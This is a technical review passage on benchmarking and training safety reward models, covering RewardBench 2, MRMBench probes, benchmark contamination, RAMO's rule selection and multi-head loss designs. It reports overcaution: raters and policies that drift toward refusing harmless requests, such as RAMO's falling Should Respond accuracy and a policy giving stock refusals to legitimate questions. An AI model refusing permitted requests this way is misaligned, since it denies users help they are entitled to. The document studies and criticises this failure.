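*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by giving the rater four responses to choose from, so guessing scores 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Safety is an exception. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.7% on the old safety section and 93.3% on the new one.

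In the published results, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 has the best safety score, 96.9%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the best average over all six domains (84.1%), scores 96.7% on safety, a difference of one item out of 450. Prompted judges do somewhat worse, with Claude Opus 4 at 89.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 88.1%. Both judges are 2025 models, and their companies' content filters may have blocked some of the test requests.

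Each safety item in RewardBench 2 has one noncompliant response and three compliant ones. The noncompliant response need not be a flat refusal, but a rater that always preferred the least compliant response would still score close to 100%. The benchmark therefore barely measures over-refusal, and a team that switches to it should keep XSTest Should Respond. The labels also reflect a particular safety policy. In one published example, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response refuses because of the risk of infection. An operator who would rather explain how to sterilise the needle should expect their rater to lose points on items like this.

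RM-Bench covers both kinds of error. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) counts 284 safety prompts that deserve a refusal and 157 that only sound alarming, such as "How to kill an enemy in Video Game?" For each of these 441 prompts, the benchmark compares better and worse responses across a three-by-three grid of writing styles, which gives 3,969 comparisons. The grid shows whether a rater prefers the longer or more polished response regardless of safety. The nine comparisons on each prompt are not independent, so the sampling error is closer to what 441 pairs would give.

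An older benchmark shows that a rater can score well on one safety test and badly on another. In *MM-EVAL*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested twelve raters on 914 safety pairs in ten languages. They translated harmful prompts and unsafe responses from WildGuard's test set and had GPT-4o-mini write the refusals. Eight of the twelve raters preferred the unsafe response more often than not. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, which had scored 87.8% on RewardBench safety, scored 14%, and GPT-4o scored 38%.

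Son and colleagues attribute the raters' low scores mainly to the adversarial wording of the WildGuard prompts, though accuracy was also 18.4% lower in languages with little online text than in English. The best rater, a Skywork model at 82%, had an advantage because its developers had trained it on adversarial examples from WildGuard's training set. The models and their scores are now dated, but a rater meant for use in Swahili or Basque still needs to be tested in those languages.

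### Looking for the dimensions inside the model

Pair accuracy shows which response a rater prefers but not why. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRMBench, which tests what information a reward model's hidden state contains. The method freezes the reward model and trains a small linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from the last token's hidden state. If the probe succeeds on new responses, the hidden state must contain information about that label.

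MRMBench has six probing tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF and the others from HelpSteer, a set of responses rated on several qualities. An easy version uses two labels per task, such as harmful and harmless, and a hard version adds a middle label, such as minor harm.

The best published harmlessness scores are 90.9% on the easy version and 87.3% on the hard one, both from GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B. No model ranked high on every dimension. UltraRM-13B got 54.5% on easy harmlessness, which fits its poor results on RewardBench's refusal subsets. Some high scores mean little. Five of the sixteen models got exactly 90.9% on easy complexity, probably because their probes gave every response the more common label.

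A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the rater's reward head may not use it. MRMBench also treats safety as one dimension out of six, so it can't show whether a model distinguishes privacy violations from hate speech. But a team with labels for each safety dimension could use the same method, training one probe per dimension on its base model before building the full rater, to see which dimensions the model already represents well.

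Wang and colleagues also checked whether probe accuracy predicts the results of training. They trained ten reward models on two Llama models, using 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, then used each one to train the same policy model. For every dimension, accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with how often the trained policy's responses beat the starting model's. They used XSTest prompts for the harmlessness comparison. These results are encouraging, but with only ten reward models, a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. More training data could also have improved the probe scores and the policies separately.

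### When the test leaks into the training data

Reward model developers build their datasets from the same public sources as the benchmarks, often without noticing. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) assembled about 80,000 preference pairs from public data and topped the RewardBench leaderboard. About 5,000 of the prompts may have overlapped with RewardBench. Retraining on a cleaned version of the data raised the scores, so the overlap doesn't seem to have inflated them.

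Developers can also tune to a benchmark without copying any of it, by choosing data and settings that raise the score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on various public datasets. Training on one dataset gave scores of 84.2% on RewardBench and 49.0% on RewardBench 2, while training on another gave 75.0% and 54.3%, so a developer relying on the old benchmark would have picked the wrong dataset. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks were less closely related for other developers' models than for their own, and suspect that developers had tuned to RewardBench.

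New prompts are the obvious remedy, and about 70% of those in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased messages from real users. Its safety prompts, however, come from CoCoNot, a public dataset about when chatbots should decline a request.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used benchmarks' labeling mistakes to detect possible leaks. They collected answers from 114 models and flagged items on which stronger models were more likely to disagree with the official label. A strong language model reviewed the flagged items across seven benchmarks and judged 81% of their labels wrong or debatable. A rater that judges responses on their merits should often disagree with such labels. Most reward models did, matching the official label on about 38% of flagged items in the preference benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2,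 matched it on 78%. The model may have seen the labels, its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark, or it may share whatever habit produced the wrong labels. Nobody outside the company can tell which without the model's training data.

The audit flagged 4% of the items it analysed in the original safety section and 7% in RewardBench 2's. Malik and colleagues report checking every safety item by hand, but Land and Bikel say roughly half were checked, and Land worked on both papers. If four in five of the flagged labels are wrong or debatable, a perfect rater would score about 94% or 95% on RewardBench 2 safety. Several models score higher, which is a reason to examine their training data before trusting them.

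A private test set gives the best protection. The team should write it before collecting training data, keep it away from the people who tune the model, and search the training data for paraphrases as well as exact copies of the test items.

### What accuracy predicts about the trained policy

A rater's benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well it will do in best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several responses and the rater picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses per prompt. The tasks included mathematics, coding and factual questions, but none tested safety. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on these tasks.

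The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The same team used 17 of the raters to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small chatbot, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. Before PPO, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on a set of general tasks. The table shows four of the raters.

| Rater's base model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
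| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, weaker training settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, reversed preference labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The rater with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy. Its base model shared an ancestor with the policy but was later trained differently. Among raters that shared the policy's lineage and training prompts, benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 led to about the same result. Very low scores predicted bad outcomes, so the benchmark is useful for rejecting raters but not for choosing among decent ones. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished rater.

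Benchmarks can also be weak predictors of PPO results for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how three benchmarks rank reward models with how the same models rank after PPO. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Wang and colleagues found stronger correlations, perhaps partly because their test matched the outcome more closely. They compared harmlessness accuracy with results on safety prompts, whereas Malik and colleagues compared an average over six domains with an average over general tasks. But ten raters are weak evidence for safety training. Before a full run, a team should briefly train its actual policy against the rater, then count the harmful answers and the refusals of harmless requests.

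## Selecting which rules decide a preference label

A preference pair has one label, so a team that rates responses on 100 rules has to combine up to 100 comparisons into that label. Rating both responses on every rule takes 200 ratings, and the ratings on irrelevant rules add noise. A short fixed list needs fewer ratings but misses rules that matter for some pairs, so some teams choose a few rules for each pair.

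### Drawing principles at random

The simplest method is to pick a rule at random. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles for judging which of two responses is less harmful. For each of 182,831 comparisons, they drew one principle at random, gave it to a language model along with the two responses, and used the model's probabilities of choosing each response as the label. Each principle therefore applied to about 11,400 comparisons. Any single label depended on the draw, but the reward model learned from all the labels, so its scores should roughly reflect the average of the 16 principles.

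The team found the resulting reward model notably more robust than one trained with a single principle, but gave no measurements. In a separate stage, where a chatbot revised its own answers, using more principles did not raise harmlessness scores. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) also picked principles at random, but from a new list. It suggests that averaging over all the principles for every comparison might give better labels, but did not test this because of the cost.

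Choosing principles at random worked for Constitutional AI because many of its principles were general and similar to each other, so almost any draw applied. Random selection works much less well for a long list of specific rules. If five rules out of 100 matter for a pair of responses, five random draws will miss all of them 77% of the time.

### How RAMO chooses

Li, Gao and colleagues built RAMO, short for "Rule-Adapter-assisted reward model", to choose rules by comparing the two responses. They began by having GPT-4 write 400 safety rules, then cut these to 100 with a determinantal point process, a method for drawing a varied subset. The method uses a matrix $K$ that records how similar each rule is to every other. It draws a subset $S$ with probability proportional to $\det(K_S)$, the determinant of the part of the matrix that covers the subset. For two rules with similarity $c$,

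$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & c\\ c & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - c^2,$$

which is 0.99 when $c = 0.1$ and 0.19 when $c = 0.9$. The dissimilar pair is about five times as likely to be drawn. Some overlap survived anyway. The final list has separate rules for guarding user privacy, supporting privacy-preserving practices and promoting awareness of privacy rights. It also has rules with little connection to safety, such as one that favours creativity and original thought.

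Llama3-70B rated how well responses followed each rule. When the team asked it for a number between 0 and 1, it mostly gave 0, 0.5 or 1, which was too coarse for ranking the rules. The team instead asked whether the response followed the rule, with "Yes", "No" and "Irrelevant" as the possible answers, and used the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No" as the score. Without the "Irrelevant" option, the probabilities fluctuated on rules unrelated to the conversation. The scores range from −1 to 1, while the paper's theory uses 0 to 1.

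Each rule then gets a selection score for the prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$:

$$q_i = \lvert \psi_i(x,A) - \psi_i(x,B) \rvert + \gamma \cdot \mathrm{sim}(x, u_i)$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the rating on rule $i$, $u_i$ is the text of the rule, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the rule. The team set $\gamma$ to 2. The preference label goes to the response with the better average rating on the five rules with the highest $q_i$.

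Computing every gap still takes 200 ratings per pair. The team did this once, for 63,000 comparisons, and trained the Rule Adapter, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, to predict the five rules from the text alone. A new pair then needs only ten ratings. The comparisons came from pairing up six models' responses to roughly 4,200 prompts, and rating all those responses on 100 rules takes about 2.5 million ratings. Since each new pair needs 190 fewer ratings with the adapter, it takes about 13,000 new pairs to offset the initial ratings.

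RAMO itself needed only 1,000 new pairs. The adapter chose the rules for each pair, Llama3-70B rated the responses, and the team trained Skywork-8B on the resulting labels with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. The rules affect only which response each label favors, and the trained model outputs a single number, so RAMO can't give an operator a separate score for privacy. The labels also omit the margin, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. Bai and colleagues got much better results from labels that kept the language model's probabilities than from labels of 0 or 1.

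### A small example

Suppose a user asks how to stop a father with dementia from driving. Response A curtly says to take the father's keys today and book a medical driving test. Response B warmly suggests letting him decide when he is ready. There are four rules, a budget of two, and scores from 0 to 1.

| Rule | A | B | Gap | Similarity to prompt | Selection score ($\gamma = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
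| Reduces risk to everyone involved | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Protects vulnerable people | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Keeps a polite tone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Guards user privacy | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

If rules were selected by score gap alone, politeness and risk would decide the label, and B would win by 0.60 to 0.55. Adding the relevance term replaces politeness with the protection of vulnerable people, and A wins by 0.85 to 0.30.

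The relevance term can't always prevent an irrelevant rule from being selected, because a large enough gap between the two responses' scores on that rule outweighs it. In the three examples that Li and colleagues publish, the similarities for a single prompt differ by at most 0.18 between the most and least relevant rules. With $\gamma = 2$, the most relevant rule therefore gets an advantage of at most about 0.36, while score gaps can reach 2.

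### Results on RewardBench

RAMO scored 95.1 on the RewardBench safety section in January 2025, ahead of more than 160 other models. *RuleAdapter* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, reports that RAMO was still first on May 25. The table compares RAMO with its starting model and with models trained on labels from other methods.

| Source of the labels | Do Not Answer | XSTest Should Respond | Safety score |
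|---|---|---|---|
| None (Skywork-8B, the starting model) | 77.2 | 96.4 | 92.7 |
| Five rules chosen by GPT-4 for each pair | 75.7 | 96.4 | 92.8 |
| Five fixed rules | 77.2 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| Five random rules for each pair | 79.9 | 95.4 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4's own preference, without rules | 79.4 | 96.0 | 93.4 |
| All 100 rules | 81.6 | 95.6 | 93.9 |
| RAMO | 91.2 | 93.2 | 95.1 |

RAMO got 18 more of the 740 pairs right than Skywork-8B. It gained 19 pairs on Do Not Answer and 7 on the other subsets in which a refusal is the better response, but lost 8 on Should Respond, where it made 17 mistakes on 250 harmless prompts compared with Skywork-8B's 9. Refusing is correct in two-thirds of the section, so a general shift towards refusals raises the score. If prompts that should be refused and prompts that should be answered count equally, RAMO scores 94.7, the all-rules model 94.3 and Skywork-8B 93.6.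 This weighting reduces RAMO's lead over the all-rules model from 1.2 points to less than half a point.

The same thing happened with two other starting models. An earlier Skywork model rose from 90.8 to 92.6 overall, while its Should Respond accuracy fell from 97.2 to 94.0. FsfairX rose from 86.6 to 87.5 overall but fell from 89.6 to 85.4 on Should Respond. Longer training made the problem worse, with RAMO's Should Respond accuracy falling from 94.0 after one pass through the 1,000 pairs to 90.0 after four. RAMO averaged 91.9 over all of RewardBench, including chat and reasoning, compared with 93.3 for Skywork-8B.

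The team may also have tuned RAMO to the benchmark, since they compared different numbers of rules and values of $\gamma$ on RewardBench itself and kept the best. Averaged over two training runs, five rules scored 94.9, while every other number they tried, from 1 to 100, scored between 93.6 and 94.2. If a few well-chosen rules make better labels, three rules or ten should show some of the benefit, but both scored 93.9, the same as all 100, so the peak at five may be partly luck. When $\gamma$ was 0.1, so that the gap decided almost everything, the score was 93.4, practically the same as with random rules.

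### Relabelled human data and trained policies

Li and colleagues also relabelled samples of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences, and compared reward models trained on the new labels with models trained on the original ones. With 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 pairs, the models trained on the new labels had safety scores of 93.6, 93.5 and 93.7, and those trained on the human labels had 92.4, 92.5 and 91.2. But at every size, the new-label models scored four or five points lower on Should Respond. With refusals and answers weighted equally, the human labels did slightly better at the two smaller sizes and the new labels did better at the largest. The experiment did not test Llama3-70B's labels without the adapter's rules, so the gain on refusals could come mainly from the larger model's judgment rather than the choice of rules.

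The team then used RAMO as the reward for PPO training on 12,000 prompts from HH-RLHF. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the score of a Llama policy with 1 billion parameters rose from 54.2 to 56.8, and the score of one with 3 billion rose from 76.7 to 77.4. The test does not measure whether a policy writes safe answers or refuses too often. The team also did not train a policy with Skywork-8B or the all-rules model as the reward, so these gains may be unrelated to how RAMO's rules were chosen.

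### Does a large gap mean a reliable rule?

The theoretical argument for RAMO is a theorem about mutual information, which measures how much the rules' votes reduce uncertainty about the true preference. With two equally likely answers, there is 1 bit of uncertainty to remove. The theorem states that picking the rules with the largest gaps removes the most. It ignores the relevance term, and its proof makes three assumptions:

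- Each response is equally likely to be the better one. This is harmless, since one can always swap the order of the responses.
- A rule with gap $d$ votes correctly with probability $\sigma(\lvert d \rvert)$, in effect.
- Once the true preference is fixed, the rules' votes are independent of each other.

The information from one rule is then

$$I(d) = 1 - h\big(\sigma(\lvert d \rvert)\big), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

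With a gap of 0.5, a rule is right 62% of the time and gives 0.04 bits of information. With a gap of 1, it is right 73% of the time and gives 0.16 bits.

The proof then mistakenly adds up the information from the chosen rules. By that sum, seven rules with a gap of 1 would supply 1.12 bits about a question whose answer contains only 1 bit. The conclusion still holds, because flipping a 73% reliable vote at random some of the time turns it into a 62% reliable one. The more reliable vote must therefore be at least as informative, whatever the other rules are.

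The assumption about gaps is much harder to defend, because it presupposes what the theorem is supposed to justify. Under this assumption, a rule becomes more reliable as its gap grows, and by the same amount for every rule. One of the team's own examples suggests otherwise. A user asks a chatbot to talk like Chandler, the sarcastic character in *Friends*. The three largest gaps, from 1.47 to 1.76, are on rules about rudeness, judgmental language and politeness, and the label favours the less sarcastic reply. The assumption implies that the rudeness rule would be right 85% of the time, but here it favours the reply that follows the user's request less closely.

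Those three rules also measure almost the same thing, so their votes are hardly independent. Another example is a request for a social media handbook for the armed forces, where four of the five chosen rules concern privacy or cybersecurity. One response has a short passage on the subject, which in effect counts four times.

Rating errors can also cause large gaps. If two responses were equally good on all 100 rules, and each rating had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the five largest gaps would still average about 0.33. The "Irrelevant" option probably reduces such errors, but choosing the largest gaps will always favour rules whose gaps are widened by the errors that remain.

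Studies in other fields suggest that the gap between two responses' overall scores helps predict which one people prefer. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared a language model's scores with human votes on 400 pairs of dementia-care responses. The difference between the two responses' average scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the direction of the vote.

Gaps on individual criteria look less useful. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) tested whether a larger gap made a language model more likely to agree with people about which conversation was more empathic. The gap in the overall score predicted agreement, but none of the gaps on six components did so significantly. The study measured empathy rather than safety, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect, but the finding is relevant to RAMO, which relies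 on gaps for individual rules.

Reliability also varies by criterion. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), language models agreed with a majority of experts 78–84% of the time on which output better addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on which was clearer to execute. A single formula linking the gap to reliability is unlikely to fit both criteria.

### Choosing rules by their accuracy

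A team with some human labels can check directly which rules predict them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model propose principles that might explain a set of preferences, removes near-duplicates, and keeps the principles that best help a model reproduce the known labels.

Selecting rules takes more labels than one might expect. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, distinguish a rule's coverage (the share of pairs it applies to) from its accuracy on those pairs. In their tests on general chat preferences, the typical rule often covered less than 10% of pairs. With 300 labelled pairs and 5% coverage, a team would have only 15 pairs for estimating a rule's accuracy.

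Picking the principles with the best individual results tended to produce lists of near-duplicates. Choosing each principle by its contribution to a majority vote gave more varied lists, but they predicted new labels no better. On one dataset, accuracy fell once the list grew beyond 20 or 30 principles, because weaker principles outvoted better ones.

A rule's accuracy also depends on the model that applies it. When two different models applied the same principle to the same pair of responses, they agreed on the better one about 73% of the time, compared with 81% for one model run twice. A team that replaced Llama3-70B with another rater would need to recheck RAMO's choice of rules.

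Agreement between models is a cheaper test because it needs no human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes CalibratedRubric, a method that drops criteria on which language models disagree. This brought the remaining scores closer to human labels. But when the study used a language model to clarify the wording of criteria, the judges agreed more with each other without agreeing more with people. A team that filters its rules by model agreement should therefore still check the remaining rules against human labels.

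## Training one model with many outputs

RAMO compares responses on many rules but trains a model with only one output. A model that scores privacy, hate and dangerous advice separately needs an output and training labels for each.

### One head per dimension

The usual design changes very little in an ordinary reward model. The last token's hidden state, $h$, goes to $K$ heads instead of one:

$$r_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

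If the scores should lie between 0 and 1, each head applies a sigmoid, $p_k = \sigma(r_k)$.

Some developers use larger heads. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation classifier, which has a separate small network for each of eight categories because a single output network for all eight caused more interference between them. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which rates research questions, gives each criterion a small transformer that reads the hidden states of the last 50 tokens. A linear head is still a sensible first choice because it trains quickly and has few parameters to overfit.

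### Matching the loss to the label

Each head can have its own loss. In this table, higher scores mean safer responses.

| Label | Loss for one head |
|---|---|
| Graded score $y$ from 0 to 1 | $(p - y)^2$ |
| Yes or no ($y = 1$ if safe) | $-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$ |
| Severity level | Average of yes-or-no losses, one per boundary between levels |
| Preference for A over B | $-\log\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ |

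Squared error pulls the output towards the average label, which suits graded scores. It works less well for yes-or-no labels, because a sigmoid head learns little from its most confident mistakes. Suppose the head outputs $p = 0.99$ for a response labelled unsafe ($y = 0$). The gradient with respect to the pre-sigmoid score $r$ is $2(p-y)\,p(1-p) \approx 0.02$ under squared error and $p - y = 0.99$ under cross-entropy, about fifty times as large.

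Severity levels have an order, which ordinary cross-entropy ignores. An ordinal head produces one risk score $s$ and compares it with a rising series of thresholds:

$$P(\text{level} > j) = \sigma(s - \beta_j), \qquad \beta_1 < \beta_2 < \dots$$

With four harm levels (none, minor, moderate and severe), a head that confidently predicts severe harm gets one boundary wrong if the true level is moderate and three if it is none, so the loss is higher when the true level is none.

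In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for images, requests and responses on 1.5 million examples labelled on a five-level scale. They used an ordinal loss and softened the labels by giving neighbouring levels some of the probability. Their 8-billion-parameter model picked the exact level for 71.5% of test examples and came within one level for 96.6%. Most of the improvement over a safe-or-unsafe classifier came from using five labels, and the ordinal loss added a smaller gain.

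For requests and responses, however, those five levels record how three existing safety classifiers voted. An insult that all three flag gets a higher level than bomb-making advice that one of them misses. When people compared pairs at least two levels apart, they judged the higher-level item riskier 80% of the time, so the votes correlate with severity but are a poor substitute for severity labels.

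When training on preference data, each head needs its own comparison, since a response can be better on privacy and worse on hate. If annotators also record how much better response $A$ is than response $B$, the loss can include a margin $m$ between their scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this loss as $-\log\sigma(r_A - r_B - m)$.

### Missing labels

Few datasets label every response on every dimension. The developers of ArmoRM, a general-purpose multi-head rater, combined public datasets into 569,000 examples covering 19 attributes, but each example has labels for only some of them. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, trained on this collection using a mask $m_k$, which is 1 if an example has a label for dimension $k$ and 0 otherwise. With an optional weight $a_k$ for each head, the masked loss is

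$$L = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, a_k\, \ell_k}{\sum_k m_k}$$

where $\ell_k$ is the loss of head $k$.

For example, annotators might give a privacy score of 0.4 to the earlier reply about where a rude neighbour works and mark it as insulting, while nobody checks it for violence. All the weights are 1.

| Head | Output | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.70 | 0.40 | $(0.70 - 0.40)^2 = 0.09$ |
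| Insult | 0.80 | 0 (unsafe) | $-\log 0.20 = 1.61$ |
| Violence | 0.95 | None | Masked |

The loss is $(0.09 + 1.61)/2 = 0.85$. If the software had filled the blank with a zero, the violence head would have added $-\log 0.05 = 3.00$, more than the other two together. Training would have pushed the head toward rating a non-violent reply as violent.

The insult head also has much more influence on the shared model than the privacy head. Before averaging, their gradients are 0.80 and 0.13. Developers can use $a_k$ to balance their influence. Dividing by the number of labels in each example makes an example with one label count as much as an example with ten. Dividing instead by the total number of labels in the batch gives every label equal weight.

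A mask can't correct for labels that come from different kinds of conversation. If all the privacy labels come from attack prompts, the privacy head gets no training on ordinary chat, so its scores there are unreliable. Labelling a few hundred ordinary responses on every dimension would at least reveal the problem.

### Rare harms

Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, or about four and two prompts in every 10,000. Because random sampling would find so few, the team supplemented it with prompts that the current classifier scored either as likely violations or close to 0.5. Selecting prompts by score yielded up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling.

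Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. These examples were built from templates that pair negative descriptions with either a group of people or an object. But adding unchecked synthetic text twice the size of the labelled dataset made the classifier worse.

Another option is to multiply the loss on unsafe examples by a weight $\omega$. This changes what the output means. A head that would have given a harm probability of $q$ will instead tend towards

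$$q' = \frac{\omega q}{\omega q + 1 - q}$$

If unsafe examples get a weight of $\omega = 20$ in training, the model predicts a 17% chance of harm where the real chance is 1%. Repeating the unsafe examples 20 times has the same effect. The order of the scores need not change, but an operator who wants real probabilities has to divide the predicted odds by $\omega$.

### One shared model or several

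Ten separate 8-billion-parameter raters take up about 160 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and each response has to go through all ten. A shared model takes up 16 gigabytes and needs one pass.

Accuracy is harder to predict because labels for one dimension can help with another, but Tanwar and Atanasova's results suggest that different aims can also interfere inside a shared model. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three reward models for conversations with images, all built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o had scored each response for helpfulness and harmlessness and set the weight of each score for that prompt. The table shows accuracy on pairs of responses whose labelled scores differed by at least 2.

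| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | – | – | 79.1% |
| Two heads, then a separately trained combiner | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Two heads and a weighted output, trained together | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

When the team used these models as rewards, the policy trained with the single-output model gave stock refusals even to legitimate questions. The policy trained with the joint model did best on nearly every measure.

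The comparison with the separate combiner isn't entirely fair. The combiner received only the two scores, not the prompt, so it couldn't reproduce weights that depend on the prompt. The joint model's heads also shared a backbone that learned from preference pairs, while the other design trained its heads on scores alone. The experiment supports having several outputs, but it didn't include a separate model for each dimension.

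A shared model can also make the same mistake on several dimensions. Suppose a response breaks two rules, and each head misses 10% of violations. If the misses are independent, both heads fail 1% of the time. If both fail because the shared model misunderstood the response, the figure could be as high as 10%. Separate models reduce this risk only if they differ in more than their heads, for example in their base model or training data. It may be worth adding a second model for the one or two dimensions where a miss would be most serious.

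Heads that share a model can still disagree, though. Wang, Zhu and colleagues froze their 8-billion-parameter model and trained separate heads to imitate three safety classifiers that often disagreed. The heads matched their classifiers 81–90% of the time.

### Results from two multi-head raters

UniRM is the reward model in UniMod, a moderation system for text and images that Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Sparse Decisions to Dense Reasoning*. It has five sigmoid heads, for quality, privacy, bias, toxicity and legality. Each of its 16,796 training examples has a label for only one head, so the software alternates between heads during training and keeps reshuffling their order.

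For the four safety heads, people rated responses from 13 models on a scale from 0 to 3, and the team converted each rating to safe or unsafe. For the quality head, a language model rewrote refusals to be warmer and more informative, and the head learned to score the rewrites higher than the originals.

The table compares UniRM's accuracy with that of GuardRank, an earlier safety rater by some of the same researchers. The last column shows the score for always giving the more common label, calculated from the test set's label counts.

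| Head | UniRM | GuardRank | Always the common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 99.3% | 33.2% | 51.2% |
| Privacy | 86.0% | 86.0% | 61.4% |
| Bias | 90.3% | 91.0% | 61.5% |
| Toxicity | 83.8% | 85.0% | 82.1% |
| Legality | 84.0% | 81.0% | 74.8% |

UniRM averages 88.7% across its five scores, compared with 75.2% for GuardRank, but almost all of the difference comes from quality, where the task was largely to recognise rewritten refusals. On the four safety scores, UniRM averages 86.0% and GuardRank 85.7%. UniRM's main advantage is speed, since it gives all five scores in one pass and GuardRank needs five. UniRM's toxicity head got only seven more of the 413 test responses right than a rater that called everything safe. Training the heads with squared error on yes-or-no labels may be part of the reason.

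To keep the heads distinct, Gu and colleagues penalised similarity between their weight vectors:

$$L_{\text{ortho}} = \sum_{i \neq j} \left(\frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}\right)^2$$

The penalty raised average accuracy by 0.06 to 0.12 percentage points on three base models, which is at most about three of the 2,100 test responses. It also made accuracy slightly more even across the heads.

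The reward model in *MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025) classifies responses instead of scoring them. It has heads for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and each head gives a probability for every level of its quality. The training labels come from UltraFeedback, with about 65,000 entries, and UltraSafety, with 3,000 harmful instructions. With two levels for each quality, the 7-billion-parameter version picked the right level 66% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter version 72%. With five levels for helpfulness and honesty, accuracy fell to 29% and 38%. Neither accuracy nor the cross-entropy loss accounts for how far a wrong level is from the right one, so an ordinal loss would probably suit the task better.

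The published formula for MOSLIM's total loss is also odd because it pools the heads' outputs before taking the logarithm. If one head gives the right level a high probability, that can offset another head's mistake. Adding the heads' separate losses avoids this.

For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues standardised the heads' outputs and averaged those specified in the prompt. In their simplest setting, the resulting policy scored 3.54 for helpfulness and 0.79 for harmlessness, compared with 2.28 and 0.72 for a policy trained with three separate reward models. Training took 164 GPU hours instead of 196. The harmlessness test used prompts from a prompt-hacking contest, which covers only a small part of safety. With the finest levels, the paper reports harmlessness scores of 0.76 in one table and 0.81 in another for what appears to be the same policy, so differences of a few hundredths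 mean little.

### Heads that predict a distribution

Suppose seven of ten annotators rate a response 0.9 for safety and three rate it 0.2. A head trained with squared error would aim for the average, 0.69, which nobody chose. A quantile head instead estimates the value below which a given share $\tau$ of the labels fall. Its loss for a label $y$ and a prediction $q$ is

$$\ell_\tau = \max\big(\tau(y-q),\; (\tau-1)(y-q)\big)$$

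With $\tau = 0.1$, the loss for predicting too high is nine times the loss for predicting too low by the same amount. In the example, the best prediction is 0.2 for $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.9 for the median, so the two outputs show that opinion is split.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) introduced QRM, a rater that predicts 19 quantiles for each of ArmoRM's 19 attributes, using 361 linear outputs on one frozen model. QRM scored higher than ArmoRM on RewardBench overall (91.2 against 90.8) but lower on safety (91.1 against 92.2). Dorka also trained a policy with a reward that penalised low quantiles. By QRM's own scores, the policy's worst responses improved and its average stayed about the same.

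Many safety labels are yes or no, including those for the one QRM attribute that was explicitly about safety. A single probability describes the whole distribution of such a label, so quantiles add nothing. They make more sense for graded scores, ideally with several annotators per response. Without repeated ratings, the head can't distinguish disagreement about one response from differences between similar responses.

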